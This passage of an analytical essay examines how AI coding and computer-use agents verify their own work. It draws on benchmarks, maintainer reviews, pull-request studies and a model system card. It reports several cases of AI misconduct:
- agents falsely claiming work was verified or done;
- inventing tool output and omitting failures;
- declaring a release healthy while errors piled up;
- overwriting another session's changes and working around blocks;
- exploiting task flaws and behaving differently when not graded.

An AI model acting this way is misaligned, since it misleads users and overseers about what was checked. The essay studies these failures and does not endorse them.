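An agent that can run a full test suite as it works no longer has to decide what to check or when the work is finished. If the suite covers everything the user needs, the agent loses little by relying on it. If the suite omits something, such as how features work together, how invalid programs are handled or whether anyone can use the library, the agent may never check it.

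Hidden grading leaves both decisions to the agent. The agents in these experiments did check their work, but they often chose convenient checks. They ran unit tests when the product needed testing in a browser, and tested the latest stage when the error was in an earlier one. Without a verifier, the user depends on the agent's choice of checks. A real pull request (a proposed change to a shared project) usually falls between the two arrangements, because the project has tests but they may not cover the new behaviour.

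An agent's score when it can run the grading tests is weak evidence of how well it would do without them, as Claude's results on the Fluent UI task show.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of training. They all used finished models that differ in size, data and rewards, so the gap between GPT-5.2's 12 bugs with test files and Kimi's 488 could have many causes. Ma and colleagues ask whether training with verifier rewards leads agents to tailor their code to a test suite, but their study cannot answer this. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised the rate at which agents exploited flaws in their tasks from 0.6% to 13.9%. That result concerns cheating rather than an agent's own checking, but it suggests that training can change how an agent treats a verifier.

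Researchers comparing two copies of a model, one trained on pass@1 and the other on pass@k, could include the Fluent UI task without the test suite, so that neither copy could rely on ready-made tests.

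## Field evidence: agents whose work has no outside verifier

On the moderate task from the earlier calculations, an agent that makes eight attempts delivers a correct result 98% of the time if a perfect verifier chooses among them, but only 40% of the time without a verifier.

Suppose the agent checks each result and withholds any it flags as wrong. It flags 60% of wrong results, close to the 61% that Luo, Wei and colleagues measured in command-line agents, and 10% of correct ones. The table shows the outcomes for 100 tasks, where a correct result scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and a withheld one scores 0.

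| | Delivered, correct | Delivered, wrong | Withheld | Average value per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-check | 40 | 60 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Withhold flagged results | 36 | 24 | 40 | +0.12 |
| Retry until the check passes | 60 | 40 | 0 | +0.20 |

When the agent withholds flagged results, 60% of delivered work is correct. The check withholds four correct results and 36 wrong ones, so it is worthwhile unless the harm from an error is less than a ninth of the benefit from a success. With eight attempts and a perfect verifier, the same check would lower the success rate from 98.3% to 97.2%, because the verifier would have rejected the wrong results anyway.

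If the agent retries until the check passes, every user gets a result, but still only 60% of the results are correct. The average value rises only because all 100 tasks have the same success rate. Suppose the agent instead solves half of them 70% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The first two rows of the table stay the same, but retrying now delivers correct work only 52% of the time and lowers the average value to +0.04. About 69% of the tasks that fail the first check are from the harder half, where four in five results that pass the check are wrong. So a failed check is also a reason to stop and tell the user.

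### Actions that happen only once

Once an agent has sent eight emails, nobody can discard seven of them, as a developer could with eight candidate bug fixes. If an action has a 1% chance of causing serious damage, doing it eight times raises the chance to about 8%, and even a perfect verifier can only detect the damage afterwards. To prevent the damage, the check has to come before the action, and the agent has to do it unless a person approves each step.

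The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model, describes several such actions by a nearly final version that Anthropic's staff used at work. In one case, a user changed a live service and asked Claude to watch for problems. Claude reported that the release was healthy after searching for only one type of error, while 77,000 errors accumulated under other names. An hour later it still saw no reason to switch the change off. A broader search would have been most useful in the first few minutes, when the user could have reversed the change before it affected many requests.

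In another case, Claude was translating test prompts and overwrote a change that a second Claude session had made to the same code branch. Anthropic calls this potentially destructive. It had picked the session as one near the median for the value of the work done, not as an example of failure.

Models that reach the same result can differ in whether they check before or after acting. Anthropic gave models a slightly wrong example of a command, supposedly from a teammate. Claude Opus 4.8 tended to read the documentation before running the correct command, while Mythos 5 was more likely to run the wrong command and then correct itself. A grader that checks only the final result could score both approaches equally, but running the command first is safe only if the wrong version does no harm.

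Checking such work afterwards is difficult even for a separate verifier. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026; not either of the Wang teams cited earlier) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen. Screenshots may not show whether the agent saved a file, and repeating its actions may not reproduce the same state. The verifier's own clicks also change that state, so the verifier gets only one try to check each result.

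Their system has a judge, which decides what to check and when to stop, and a second model that carries out the checks on the computer. When the judge was an ordinary model following instructions, its verdicts matched the true outcome 68% to 70% of the time, averaged over three benchmarks. This held for judges ranging from a 4-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.4.

Wang and colleagues then trained the small judge with a reward for correct verdicts that was larger when the judge needed no further checks. The penalty for a wrong verdict was larger if the judge had not checked first. Agreement rose to 74%. One task required an agent to add notes to every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4 asked for a comparison of all the slides and never reached a verdict, while the trained judge looked for a single slide without notes, which was enough to prove failure. A model can therefore learn to choose good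 checks, though the trained judge was still wrong about a quarter of the time.

### Work that passes tests but is not ready to merge

Tests don't cover everything a user wants from a fix. It should also follow the project's conventions, leave unrelated code alone and be easy for the next developer to understand. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measured how much this matters in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 fixes written by AI models, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one.

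The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that a model with a 34% approval rate scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the benchmark's tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the fixes than when the tests did.

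Some of the rejected fixes did not solve the problem or broke other code, and an agent might have found those faults by running the program. Others worked but were badly written. Using the same tests to choose among more attempts would not make the delivered fixes more acceptable.

The study does not show that the models could not write acceptable fixes. Each model submitted its work once and got no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise theirs after review. METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. However, METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made approval easier.

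A benchmark can include some of these standards in its grading. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the coding company Cognition built with more than 20 open-source maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers listed the faults that would stop them from merging a change. A solution with any of these faults scores 0, and the rest get a score based on quality.

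In one task, the agent had to write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout the program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was the same as if it had used the function for every line, so no test of the program's behavior could detect the omission. But if a developer later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line of this warning would go to the new place.

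FrontierCode also evaluates the agent's own tests by running them on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. A test that passes both before and after the fix provides no evidence that the fix works. This method is one of the few direct measures of how well agents check their work, although a test can also fail on the old code for a trivial reason, such as calling a function that does not exist yet.

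Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more criteria that a solution must meet. Many of the criteria concern thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the agent could infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of a program, a thorough agent checks whether similar parts have the same bug and fixes it there too.

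The best model at the benchmark's launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. A mergeable solution can still lose points for quality, so the share of its solutions that met every essential requirement was at least that high. Scores varied much more between models than on the previous version. Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The new version has larger tasks as well as stricter grading, so thoroughness may account for only part of the difference. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

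Maintainers can miss things too. In 80% of the new tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition's checks found a security flaw in one of the merged changes. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests from real projects often check one particular change and may reject other valid solutions to the same problem.

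### What agents leave for reviewers

A pull request often includes test files, and a reviewer may take them as a sign that the agent checked its work. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) examined what such files contain in *All Smoke, No Alarm*. They collected 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents from GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, and extracted the lines the agents added to test files. This gave 86,156 sets of additions, one for each test file in each pull request.

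They sorted the additions by the strongest kind of assertion each contained. Weak additions had no assertions, or checked only that something existed, that a condition was true or that one piece of code had called another. Strong ones compared a result with an expected value, checked for a particular error or type, or combined several such checks. Of the additions, 80.2% were weak.

That figure overstates the problem in one respect, because an agent may add a few lines to a test file that already has good assertions, and those lines alone would count as weak. Banik and colleagues therefore looked separately at new test files, which the agent had written entirely. The share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Even a test with no assertions can be useful, because it fails if the program crashes.

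A strong assertion can also test the wrong thing. The classification program matched patterns in the code and did not check whether the expected values were right. It assigned the same category as human reviewers to 86.7% of the additions they labelled.

Pull requests with several kinds of strong assertion were merged less often than those with only weak tests (59.7% versus 72.6%), but they also contained 4.2 times as much new code and came from more popular projects. After Banik and colleagues adjusted for the agent, the size of the change and other differences, the strongest tests were associated with 28% higher odds of a merge, which would raise a 60% chance to about 66%. Reviewers may value good tests, or agents may write better tests when the rest of their work is also better.

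As in the experiments on SWE-bench Verified, test files do not record every check that an agent ran. These omissions still affect users, who cannot rerun a check that no longer exists.

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* covers 230 pull requests by agents that projects merged in May and early June 2026. GitHub showed no human reviewer for 44.3% of them. The person who ran the agent may still have read the code, but if nobody did, any faults that the automatic tests missed entered the project.

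### Claims about checks that never ran

A user who sees one result often relies on the agent's account of how it tested that result. Anthropic used Claude to look for clear mistakes in 886 everyday uses of its new model by staff. The table shows four of the groups of mistakes it found.

| What Claude did | Uses, of 886 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
| Reported work as done or verified when it was not | 16 | 1.8% |
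| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 | 1.0% |
| Invented details it had never observed | 3 | 0.3% |

In one of the 16 cases, a user asked Claude to rebuild a revenue report. Claude was supposed to run the report, but it only examined the code and simulated parts of the process. It then told the user the work was "verified end-to-end". The user immediately ran the report, and it failed.

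In another case, Claude was testing a new system for storing passwords and other credentials. It wrote that one customer's requests could end up using another customer's credentials. When the user questioned this, Claude found that it had opened a test session for the problem but had never done anything in it. Claude made a milder version of the same mistake in the translation session, where it cited an earlier successful run as proof that its code worked, although it had changed the code since.

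If the 1.8% rate held for every job, a user who gave the agent 50 jobs would have about a 60% chance of receiving at least one false report that work was done or verified. The share of Claude's verification claims that are false could be much higher than 1.8%, because the 886 uses include some in which it made no such claim. The model that searched for mistakes may also have missed some, especially where a false claim looked plausible.

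Anthropic also tested directly for false claims, in one test by having a user ask for the output of a tool that the model did not have. Mythos 5 avoided inventing the output 87% of the time, compared with 95% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic built the test from requests that had misled an older Claude model, so Mythos 5's 13% failure rate is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use.

In another test, each model had to summarize a record of coding work that contained clear failures, such as failing tests. Earlier Claude models failed to mention the problems more than half the time. According to Digital Applied (2026), the system card shows omission rates of 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. So working without a verifier doesn't inevitably lead to false reports, and newer models can report failures they can see much more often.

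But an honest summary can still omit a failure the agent never looked for. The summary test showed the model the failures, whereas in the revenue case Claude had to run the report to discover that it did not work. Newer models are also not always more honest. Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models because it more often follows instructions to make claims it knows are false.

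### Training a model to withhold doubtful answers

Under 0/1 scoring, an abstention earns no more than an error, so developers who want a model to abstain need a different reward. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026; not the Luo team that studied command-line agents) designed one in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*. Their model gives an answer and a confidence level. The system delivers the answer only if the confidence reaches a set threshold, and otherwise leaves the question to a person.

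This can work even if the stated confidence is inaccurate as a percentage. A model that gives its correct answers a confidence of 0.6 and its wrong ones 0.5 is poorly calibrated, but a threshold between the two separates them perfectly. Luo and colleagues therefore reward the model for ranking its correct answers above its wrong ones.

During training, the model makes many attempts at a batch of questions, and the system ranks all N attempts from least to most confident. The attempt in position r has the weight

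1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − r + 1)

Each attempt's reward is its weight if it is correct and minus its weight if it is wrong. With four attempts, the weights are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08, from least to most confident, so the penalty for an error is more than eight times larger on the most confident attempt than on the least confident. As in ordinary training, the system then compares each attempt's reward with the rewards for other attempts at the same question.

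The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on multi-step reasoning questions. Each figure is the accuracy of the answers in which the model was most confident. The calibration reward is an earlier method that trains a model to state accurately how likely it is to be right.

| Training | Similar questions: top 10% | Similar questions: top 50% | Other benchmarks: top 10% | Other benchmarks: top 50% |
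|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 37.8% | 59.1% | 54.9% |
| Outcome reward | 45.5% | 41.8% | 52.6% | 53.1% |
| Calibration reward | 53.5% | 50.4% | 53.5% | 55.3% |
| Ranking reward | 66.0% | 57.2% | 62.0% | 59.5% |

On other benchmarks, training with the ordinary outcome reward made the model's most confident answers less accurate than before. Luo and colleagues also compared confidence on questions that all three trained models answered correctly or all three got wrong. The model trained with the outcome reward had an average confidence of 1.00 when it was right and 0.98 when it was wrong. With the ranking reward, the averages were 0.89 and 0.52. An outcome reward can therefore leave a model's confidence almost useless for warning users about wrong answers, even when the model is about as accurate as one whose confidence does help.

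The researchers then tested the models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, where the models answered 57% to 59% correctly. To deliver only a set of answers that was at least 75% accurate overall, the researchers chose a confidence threshold on half of the questions and applied it to the other half. The model trained on outcomes could not reach the target at any threshold. The model trained with the calibration reward delivered 1.4% of its answers, with 72.2% accuracy, and the one trained with the ranking reward delivered 3.0%, with 78.9% accuracy.

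These percentages come from only 13 correct answers out of 18 and 30 out of 38. With so few answers, the second model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 89%, so the test does not establish that it meets the target or beats the first model. The strict threshold also leaves 97% of the questions to a person. If the penalty for an error equals the reward for a correct answer, answering everything is better, averaging about +0.16 per question compared with +0.02 for the strict threshold. The strict threshold becomes better once the penalty is about 1.35 times the reward.

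This method needs an answer key only during training, so an outside verifier can help build a self-check that later works without it. Luo and colleagues also found that the ranking carried over to short programming problems, which were not part of the training. They did not test it on agents that work for hours and take actions along the way. Such an agent would need to judge how confident it is in each risky step before taking it, as well as in the final result.

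### Finding the cause

Field records can reveal missing tests and false claims, but they cannot show whether pass@k training or best-of-n selection caused them. The agents in the pull-request data differ in their models, tools, instructions and users. Results also vary with the type of work. Banik and colleagues found strong assertions in 25.6% of test additions for bug fixes and 18.2% of those for new features. They suggest that training rewards plausible-looking code more than it rewards reasoning about what a program should do, but finished pull requests contain no evidence about training.

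Pull requests also omit the failed attempts in best-of-n. If a developer runs eight agents and submits the one fix that works, the pull request shows only that fix. If it appears untested, the agent may look careless even though the developer tested all eight fixes. Developers may also use several attempts because they already distrust the agent's checks, in which case best-of-n would be a response to that distrust rather than a cause of weak checking.

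Anthropic reports that its model reasoned about being graded more often as training went on, but less often in conditions resembling ordinary use. A model may therefore behave differently when it no longer expects a grader, though Anthropic was not comparing pass@1 and pass@k training.

A company that offers parallel agents could test whether agents check their work less when they expect someone to choose among several results. It would randomly assign similar requests to one agent or to eight, tell half of the agents in each group how many others were working on the task, and record every check they made, including those in discarded attempts. This experiment would not show how training affects checking.
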